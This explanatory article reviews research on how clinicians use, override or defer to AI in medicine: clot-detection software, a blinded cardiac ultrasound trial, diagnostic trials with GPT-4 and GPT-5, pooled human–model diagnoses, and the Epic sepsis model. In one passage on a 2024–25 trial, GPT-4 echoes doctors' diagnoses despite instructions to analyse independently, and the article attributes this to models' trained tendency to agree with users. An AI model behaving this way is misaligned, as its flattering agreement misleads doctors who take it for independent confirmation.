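Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year. That share fell to about 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. The fall was the same for emergency department scans alone.

Radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that the AI's flags were usually right. If so, they were overcoming automation neglect, the habit of giving an AI's predictions too little weight. Or they may have developed automation bias and stopped checking the flags carefully. Hospitals may also have encouraged them to agree with the AI, to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

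The rejection rate can't distinguish learning from growing deference. Suppose the AI raises 1,000 flags a year, 900 for real clots and 100 that are false alarms.

| Invented example | Flags rejected | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 80 | 220 | 760 |
| Later, if radiologists learned which flags to trust | 120 | 80 | 40 | 940 |
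| Later, if they just accepted more flags | 120 | 32 | 88 | 844 |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases, and accuracy rises because most flags are right. But the radiologists who learned are now more accurate than the AI alone, which is right 900 times. Those who just accepted more flags are less accurate than the AI and diagnose clots in 68 patients who have none, compared with 20.

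To find out which of these happened, researchers would need to check whether the AI's flags were correct in a random sample from each year, including flags that radiologists accepted. Specialists could re-read those scans without seeing the AI's output or the original report. A hospital could also hide the AI's output on a random selection of scans until the radiologist had recorded an opinion. If radiologists did worse on these scans than they had before the hospital adopted the AI, they had probably come to depend on it.

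A third possibility is that the AI raised fewer doubtful flags in later years, so rejections would have fallen even if the radiologists behaved as before. The diagnosis rate is weak evidence on this point. The AI flagged about 11% of scans overall. If that share was constant, accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% should have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, but it varied from 7% to 14% from month to month, which could easily hide a rise of that size.

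They plan to use the way patients are assigned to radiologists, which may be almost random. If it is, each radiologist sees a similar mix of patients, so differences in diagnoses and in patients' later health are more likely to reflect the radiologists than the patients. That could help show whether the AI changed radiologists' skill or only their willingness to diagnose a clot.

### Differences between radiologists

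Some radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's positive findings in the fifth year, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. Much of this spread could be chance, because many radiologists saw few positive findings. A radiologist who saw two and rejected one would count as rejecting half. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, enough for only about seven positive findings a year. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read 300 between them, which would produce about 32 positive findings.

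The 42 busiest radiologists read more than three-quarters of the scans. On average they rejected 16% of the AI's flags, about the same as the other radiologists. The variation in rejection rates among these 42 would be a better measure of real disagreement about the AI.

Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons. Years of experience made no clear difference.

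Radiologists could also hover over an alert to see the image that had triggered it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Share of alerts examined | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19% |
| 18% | 12% |
| 26% | 9% |
| 45% | 19% |

They suggest that radiologists who rarely looked were bypassing the AI, while those who looked most often were examining its evidence and finding faults. If so, the same rejection rate can come from careless or careful overrides. Disagreeing with the AI could also be what led radiologists to look, since one who sees no clot has good reason to check what the AI marked.

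### Follow-up scans

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients' later scans for evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had analysed, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. When a radiologist had overridden the AI to diagnose a clot, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans.

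The published percentages and test statistics correspond to only 48 follow-up patients in that group, 26 of whom (54%) had a radiologist who had rejected the AI's flag. This does not mean that the radiologists were wrong 54% of the time.

| First scan | Follow-up: no clot | Follow-up: radiologist only | Follow-up: both find a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found a clot, AI did not | 26 | 15 | 7 |
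| AI found a clot, radiologist did not | 17 | 1 | 8 |

More than 90% of the patients whose radiologist overrode the AI to diagnose a clot had no second scan within 30 days. Those who did are also unlikely to be typical, because doctors usually repeat a scan when a patient has new symptoms or the first result was unclear.

Treatment also makes it hard to check a diagnosis against a later scan. Patients diagnosed with a clot usually get blood thinners, which stop it growing while the body breaks it down. A clear scan three weeks later may mean that the diagnosis was wrong or that the treatment worked. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot at first, both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans.

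Some of the AI flags that radiologists rejected may have been correct. In eight of the 26 patients, both the AI and the radiologist saw a clot on a later scan. The first radiologist may have missed the clot, or it may have formed after the first scan.

The study also has no independent record of the diagnosis. The researchers took it from the radiologists' written reports, so a patient whose radiologist saw a clot that wasn't there is recorded as having one. The 15 patients in whom only the radiologist found a clot both times may have had clots that the AI could not detect, but the second radiologist may also have read the first report and repeated its mistake.

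Death rates don't settle the matter either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days of the first scan rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI to 5.1% afterwards, a larger increase than chance would readily explain. The later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the rise is poor evidence against the AI.

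### Studies that checked who was right

Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, compared radiologists' readings of 32,501 lung scans with those of an AI system from the company Aidoc. The two disagreed on 2.2% of the scans (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*), and chest specialists reviewed every disagreement. The specialists sided with the radiologist on 85.6% of the suspected clots that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had rejected, and on 89.8% of the clots that only the radiologist had found.

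That is about 715 disagreements, with the radiologist right in roughly 630 and wrong in 80. If the specialists' verdicts are correct, the radiologists' final answers were much more accurate than the AI's. This is strong evidence that experts can still improve on AI predictions in this task.

However, the review covered only cases where the radiologists and the AI disagreed. The reported sensitivity of 99.2% for Northwell's radiologists with the AI's help therefore leaves out any clot that both missed. This kind of audit is also badly suited to detecting automation bias, because it catches fewer of the radiologists' mistakes the more they defer to the AI. If a radiologist wrongly accepts a false alarm, for example, the case counts as an agreement and isn't reviewed.

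A planned study would check some of the missing cases. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a plan to compare a hospital's scans from the year before and the year after it introduces AI. Chest specialists will re-read a subset of the scans, including some with no reported clot.

The AI sometimes outperforms radiologists who work without it. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, researchers ran an AI system on scans of 3,316 patients that radiologists had already reported. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and raised nine false alarms, while the AI missed 23 clots and raised two false alarms.

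Combining doctors' readings with AI may give the best results. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared doctors alone, AI alone, and the two together at three hospitals.

| | Missed clots | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Radiologists alone | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Radiologists with AI | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The AI missed fewer clots than the radiologists but raised three times as many false alarms, so each could correct the other's typical mistake. In one case the AI mistook lymph nodes for a clot. A radiologist who looks at the marked spot can recognise a lymph node, which is easier than searching hundreds of images for a small clot. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were given only a probability, without a marked spot to check.

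An earlier study by Rothenberg and colleagues found much less benefit. Radiologists read 503 scans without Aidoc's software and 1,023 with it, according to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* The software didn't improve accuracy or reduce the overall share of clots missed. It did reduce misses of clinically insignificant clots, which may not be worth treating.

### A blinded trial of heart ultrasound

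In the lung studies, radiologists knew which findings came from the AI, so their trust in it could affect how often they overrode it. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists corrected first readings without being told whether each came from a sonographer or the AI, which removed most of this influence.

The trial measured the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after it contracts, the ejection fraction is (120 − 50) / 120, or 58%. Doctors use the figure to decide on treatment. At 35%, for example, they may consider implanting a defibrillator. Normally a sonographer, a technician who specialises in ultrasound, traces the chamber's outline on the video, and software calculates the volumes.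 A cardiologist then checks the outline and can change it.

He et al. randomly assigned 3,495 heart ultrasound examinations from 2019 at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles to a first reading by either AI or one of 25 experienced sonographers. The AI was trained on 144,184 videos recorded at Stanford. Ten cardiologists then made the final readings in their usual software, but the results did not affect anyone's care.

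| | AI read first | Sonographer read first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the reading by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Cardiologist made any change | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Average size of change | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Change crossed the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average gap between final reading and the 2019 reading | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

Cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of examinations and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest, so the blinding worked well, though not perfectly. To keep the cardiologists blinded, the researchers had the AI trace only one heartbeat, as a busy sonographer would, although it could have traced them all. The AI may therefore be capable of more than the trial showed.

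Because the cardiologists were blinded, they probably didn't make fewer changes to the AI's readings just because they trusted AI or felt less comfortable correcting a machine than a colleague. They must have found the AI's outlines more acceptable on their merits. The advantage disappeared on poor-quality images, where the average change was 4.2 points for the AI and 4.3 for the sonographers.

Blinding does not remove anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. The final readings differed from the first readings by about 3 or 4 points, but from the 2019 cardiologists' readings by 6 or 7. Cardiologists who had not seen a first reading would probably have disagreed with the AI more often. A low override rate can therefore mean that readings are accurate, or only that they are plausible enough to leave alone.

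The trial had no firm reference standard, such as a measurement from another type of scan. The 2019 reading is the closest thing to an independent check, because neither the trial's AI nor its sonographers influenced it. Final readings that started from the AI's were about a point closer to it, so AI help made cardiologists more consistent with their colleagues, though not necessarily more accurate.

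The trial by He and colleagues showed that the AI's initial readings were better than the sonographers' by these measures. Its main results don't include how far the AI's unedited readings were from the 2019 readings, so they don't show whether the cardiologists' changes improved on the AI.

### Later heart ultrasound trials

No later trial seems to have repeated this design. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) reviews the main studies of AI in heart ultrasound and lists no other blinded comparison of AI and sonographers as first readers.

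A Japanese trial by Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) covered 585 screening examinations. Four sonographers worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and cardiologists completed the reports without knowing whether the sonographers had used AI. According to Heo and colleagues, AI cut the average examination from 14.3 to 13.0 minutes, while the number of measurements per examination more than tripled. These results concern speed and completeness, not how often cardiologists overrode the AI.

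*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) tested AI for a narrowed heart valve. Its five cardiologists read 100 examinations without the AI, then trained on it and read another 100 with it, so they knew when they were seeing its results. Any change in their answers could therefore reflect their opinion of the AI or the practice they gained on the first 100, as well as the quality of the AI's results.

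## Doctors diagnosing written cases with a language model

A language model such as ChatGPT can suggest a diagnosis from a description of almost any patient, whereas the AI systems for lung scans and mammograms each do one job. Researchers usually test this ability with written cases, which summarise a patient's symptoms, examination and test results and have a known diagnosis. Many researchers also score the model alone on the same cases, so we can compare it with doctors who used it.

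### The 2023 trial with GPT-4

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors, 24 of them still in specialist training. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, through ChatGPT. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been released publicly, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data.

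For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing who had written it.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 6 |
| Findings that count against them | 6 |
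| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this range excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the six cases, three times each. Its median score was 92%, significantly higher than either group of doctors scored. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 points. Google's earlier study *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) also found that a language model did better alone than doctors did with its help.

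The scoring probably favoured GPT-4. Twelve of the 19 points were for findings, and a doctor got no points for a finding left out. A language model can list every finding in seconds, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may skip what seems obvious. GPT-4 may also have helped the doctors in a way the total score doesn't show. The odds of reaching a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high for doctors with GPT-4 as for those without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

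### How the doctors used GPT-4

GPT-4 usually got better instructions when it worked alone than when doctors used it. For the solo runs, the researchers entered the full text of each case with a prompt they had written and refined to explain the task. The doctors could ask whatever they liked, but they had no training in writing prompts, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group used such tools less than once a month or never. A doctor who asks only for common causes of fever and a rash will get a general list, because the question includes nothing else about the patient.

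The 92% therefore measures GPT-4's performance with a careful prompt, and the doctors may have received worse advice. Some may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it, which would be a failed override, while others may never have seen it. The trial did not test these explanations. It also did not collect the doctors' answers before they consulted GPT-4, so nobody can count how often they changed their minds.

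A companion trial on decisions about patients' care, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 doctors on five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

### The AI first or the doctor first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way of working with GPT-4 would help doctors. In the winter of 2024–25, they gave the same six cases to a new group of 70 doctors and used the same scoring. This time GPT-4 had detailed instructions for working with a doctor, and the doctors pasted in the whole case.

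In one group, the doctors read the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the other, they answered first, then gave the AI the case along with their answers. The AI produced its own analysis and a table comparing it with theirs, with criticisms of each diagnosis, and the doctors could then revise their answers. Their first answers were also scored to measure how doctors did without AI.

| | 2023 trial (medians) | 2024–25 trial (means) |
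|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

Both groups scored higher than doctors without AI, and close to but no higher than the AI alone. The AI's score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real gap of a few points.

Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, because the unassisted doctors and the AI alone scored about as well as in 2023. But these doctors also had more experience with AI, and pasting in the full case may have been enough to get them better advice.

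In the doctor-first group, consulting the AI raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on these parts than the doctor-first group. The researchers suspect that advice is more persuasive before a doctor has settled on an answer. That helps when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, as it was here, but would do harm if the AI were less accurate.

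The order also changed the AI's answers, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's opinion. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses in 29 cases from each group with those that doctors had made without help. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because their training rewards answers that people like.

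A doctor may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when the AI's answer is partly based on the doctor's own. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar mistake when they treated two readings of one image as separate evidence. Doctors can get a more independent second opinion by withholding their own until the AI has answered.

### GPT-5 and kidney disease

A newer model outperformed the doctors it assisted by a larger margin. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them French and three-quarters of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's first three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. Doctors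 who saw GPT-5's suggestions were right 57.5% of the time, about halfway between the two.

The doctors in the AI group answered once before seeing GPT-5's suggestion and once after. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Poor prompting by the doctors cannot explain the 93 errors, because the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance.

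The trial provides less evidence about how doctors respond to wrong advice. Bentegeac and colleagues report that doctors changed only 1 of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5. But 69 seems to be the total number of correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so the figure does not show how often doctors resisted GPT-5 when it was wrong.

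Only 25.4% of the AI group's first answers were correct, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who had no AI. The group may have been weaker by chance, or its members may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the AI group's final score and the other doctors' score is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group. Even 20 points may overstate the benefit in ordinary practice, because the comparison group had no reference sources to consult.

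### Training doctors to use the model

Training might help if doctors use language models badly. The most often cited trial of this is *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, which involved 60 doctors in Pakistan. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), every participant was to complete at least ten hours of training on GPT-4o, including how to write prompts and evaluate the output. Bentegeac and colleagues report that doctors with access to the model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it.

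*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a lecture announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, attributes this gain to the training. But both groups had the training and only one had the model, so the trial measured how much the model helped trained doctors. Testing the effect of training would require an untrained group with the model. Training may help explain why the gain was much larger than in the 2023 American trial, but the Pakistani doctors also started from a much lower score and used a newer model. The comparison also doesn't show whether the trained doctors with the model did as well as GPT-4o alone.

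### Wrong advice

The same research programme then tested whether trained doctors would notice bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, some doctors in Pakistan received recommendations containing deliberate errors, while others received error-free ones. Those given the errors were 14 percentage points less accurate, according to KAUST. Because the comparison group had good advice, some of that gap may come from losing its benefit, and doctors with no advice might have done just as badly.

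A Spanish study avoided this problem by generating AI advice for every case but hiding it in some. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses and further questions. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's top suggestion.

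| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant even when its suggestion was hidden from them, presumably because both were working from the same conversation. Without those cases for comparison, researchers would have attributed all 29 shared errors to the AI, although about 20 would probably have happened anyway.

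Doctors agreed with the assistant's suggestion about 17 percentage points more often when they saw it, whether it was right or wrong. Good advice therefore swayed them little or no more than bad advice, although the numbers are small and the rise for wrong advice could be due to chance. The doctors still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. They included the correct diagnosis in their first three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases.

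The assisted doctors' accuracy did not differ significantly from the assistant's, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the two were equally accurate. One author worked for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Studies in real clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The AI read their notes during the visit and offered advice. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

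An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had shown a red alert, its most serious warning. The panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the panel considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified.

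By the panel's standard, at least 521 of the 805 decisions to ignore some or all of the advice were unjustified, even if every decision to follow it fully was among those 716. But the panel did not see the patients. A clinician may have ignored advice to order a test because the patient could not pay for it, or because of an examination finding that was not in the notes.

The trial had no group that received the AI's decisions unchanged, so it cannot show whether the assisted clinicians were better or worse than the AI alone. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* has the same limitation, though it covers a much larger set of 102,059 online consultations. Clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9% of them and a diagnosis anywhere on its list in 84.2%. These figures measure agreement with the AI, because the clinicians had seen its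 list. Nobody knows how many of the remaining choices were improvements.

### Pooling the diagnoses of doctors and models

None of the trials that scored the model alone found that doctors using it did clearly better. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found no consistent advantage for doctors working with a model over the model alone. Yet doctors can know things that would improve a model's answers even if they cannot tell when to override it.

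Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found good evidence that doctors and AI models together diagnose written cases most accurately. The researchers used 2,133 cases and 40,762 answers from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors practise on written cases. The doctors answered without seeing the AI's output. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases.

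Software matched different names for the same disease, then pooled the ranked lists by a fixed rule. Each diagnosis earned points from every list that included it:

points = weight of the source / rank on its list

The weights depended on how accurate each model and the doctors as a group had been on a separate fifth of the cases. In this invented example, the model has a weight of 0.6 and a single doctor has 0.4.

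| Diagnosis | Model's rank | Doctor's rank | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | 1 | 0.6/2 + 0.4/1 = 0.7 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | not listed | 0.6/1 = 0.6 |
| Pericarditis | not listed | 2 | 0.4/2 = 0.2 |

The model ranked pneumonia first, but the pooled answer is pulmonary embolism. The doctor's opinion changed the result only because the model had also listed pulmonary embolism. Otherwise, pulmonary embolism would have earned 0.4 points and pneumonia would have stayed first. With pooling, nobody has to decide whether to trust the doctor or the model in this case.

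Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, and the five combined beat 85% of the doctors. Adding one doctor's list of diagnoses to any of the models still improved accuracy, and adding more doctors improved it further.

Pooling diagnoses from doctors and models worked because they made different mistakes. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Doctors missed it in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to give the same wrong answer than two wrong models were.

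The medical dictionary the researchers used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so there are many ways to be wrong. If a doctor and a model independently name the same disease, it is probably the right one. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a cloudy patch, because two readers who are both wrong must give the same answer.

This advantage depends on the doctors and the model making their diagnoses independently. If the doctors had read the model's list first, they would probably have repeated more of its mistakes. If the model had been given the doctors' diagnoses, it might have repeated them, as GPT-4 seems to have done in the trial by Everett and colleagues. A hospital that wanted to pool diagnoses would need to collect the doctor's and the model's answers before showing either one to the other.

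The benefit may be smaller in practice. Adding a doctor helped the best model least, so stronger models may gain less. Zöller and colleagues regard their improvement as an upper limit because the website favours instructive cases, while most cases in clinics are straightforward and leave fewer errors to correct. Two of the researchers co-founded the Human Diagnosis Project and have a financial interest in it. The study did not test what happens when a doctor receives the pooled answer. If the doctor can reject it, the benefit again depends on how well they judge when to do so.

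### What written cases leave out

Someone has already done much of a doctor's work before a written case is diagnosed. They have questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which results to write down. For the 2023 trial, the researchers replaced the name of a telltale rash with the description "purple, red, lacy rash" to make the diagnosis less obvious. But the doctors and GPT-4 still did not have to notice the rash on a patient's skin or decide that it mattered.

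That selection provides clues to the diagnosis. A summary that mentions a recent trip abroad often does so because the trip is relevant, whereas a real patient may mention a trip, a new dog and an argument at work, none of which may be relevant. The editors of the Human Diagnosis Project also check that each case contains enough information to support the correct diagnosis. With a real patient, doctors may not have enough information, and the patient may have two illnesses at once or one that no test can yet identify.

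Written cases also remove a doctor's best reason to override an AI, which is having information the AI lacks. A doctor at the bedside may see how ill the patient looks or learn which drugs they have stopped taking. In a written case, the doctor and the model have the same facts, so the doctor will rarely find anything like Meehl's broken leg. Because the doctors who rejected GPT-5's correct suggestions had only their own judgment to go on, their results are a poor guide to how doctors would do with extra information.

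Language models have generally done less well in more realistic tests. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues in which the models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models in such a review will be older than GPT-5, so the figure probably understates what current models can do.

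In the Spanish simulation, the doctors questioned the patients and requested each examination, so the assistant's own score depended on them. It could diagnose only from the doctor's questions and the patient's answers, so a doctor who forgot to ask about chest pain made the assistant less accurate too. A test of what an AI can do alone would have to let the AI question the patient itself. The AI would still need someone to feel the abdomen or listen to the heart, and to report the findings accurately.

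## The Epic sepsis alert, which clinicians outperformed

Most of the AI systems described so far were about as accurate as the experts who used them, or more accurate. The Epic Sepsis Model was much less accurate, although hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Clinicians who ignored one of its alerts were usually right to do so. Some of its apparent accuracy came from the clinicians, because its inputs included treatments they had already ordered.

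### Sepsis and the original model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors try to start treatment with antibiotics and intravenous fluids early. But the first signs of sepsis, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, also occur in many other illnesses, and no single test can confirm the diagnosis.

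Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it added a sepsis model to that software. Epic had developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches the hospital's cut-off. Epic recommended a cut-off between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

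Hospitals that already had Epic's software could switch the model on without building anything. Epic claimed in its information sheet that the model could distinguish a patient with sepsis from one without at least 76% of the time (an AUC of at least 0.76). According to Healthcare Innovation, nobody had independently checked this claim when Michigan's hospital system licensed the model.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

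*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. Its AUC was only 0.63.

With a cut-off of six, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of them. It flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis (the positive predictive value), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, assuming they checked each patient only once. If they had checked again every time the score was above the cut-off, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case.

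Clinicians were already treating most of the patients the model flagged correctly, so those patients did not need the alert. The study counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours after. The table combines the published counts with Healthcare Innovation's report that 60% of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics.

| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
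|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alert | about 1,030 | about 680 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,690 | about 860 | 2,552 |

Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to about 66% of the patients with sepsis, twice the share that the model flagged. The comparison is not quite fair because it leaves out false alarms, and doctors also give antibiotics to many patients who turn out not to have sepsis.

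The alert could have helped mainly the 183 patients whom it flagged and clinicians had not treated in time. Staff would have had to check 38 patients to find each of them. The 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis and about 21% of those who did not get timely antibiotics. Jercich mistakenly reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model identified only 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed.

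Even 21% is a poor result, because the model also raised alerts in 17% of the stays without sepsis. It flagged 39% of the patients with sepsis who did get timely antibiotics, so it was much better at flagging patients clinicians had already recognised than those they had been slow to treat.

False alarms also became more common when the mix of patients changed. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. Across 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after it, according to EHRIntelligence.

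### Predictions that borrow the clinician's suspicion

Suppose a doctor notices at 2 pm that a patient is shivering and confused, and orders antibiotics. The order is one of the model's inputs, so its score rises above the cut-off at 2.20 pm. At 3 pm the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that counts every prediction made before 3 pm will credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor acted first.

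Epic's developers made this more likely by defining the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They looked for the first order that suggested a clinician suspected sepsis, which could be for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a test of lactate, which often rises in severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

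| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's measured performance ranges from excellent to useless depending on which predictions are included. Only the last row tests whether it could have alerted clinicians to sepsis they did not already suspect, and on that test it did no better than chance. Excluding predictions made after a blood culture order lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while excluding those made after an order for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, so the larger drop is consistent with the model relying on their suspicion.

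The Epic model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall in its AUC. Less is known about a patient early in a stay, so any model will do worse then. To measure this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is more than half of the Epic model's 0.15, so more than half of the Epic model's drop might have occurred even if it hadn't relied on clinicians' suspicion.

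The scoring may also have made the last figure, an AUC of 0.47, too low. The study used each patient's highest score within the period it counted. A patient without sepsis who stays four days and has none of these orders gets nearly 300 scores, while a patient whose doctor orders a blood culture after three hours gets about nine, so the first patient has many more chances of a high score. The AUC therefore means only that there was no evidence the model could find sepsis before clinicians did, not that a low score was a warning sign.

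Other hospitals had similar problems with timing. EHRIntelligence described research in which clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate cut-offs. At cut-offs of eight to ten, the model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients usefully earlier than the clinicians did. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a median warning of zero minutes before sepsis began in two county emergency departments in Houston.

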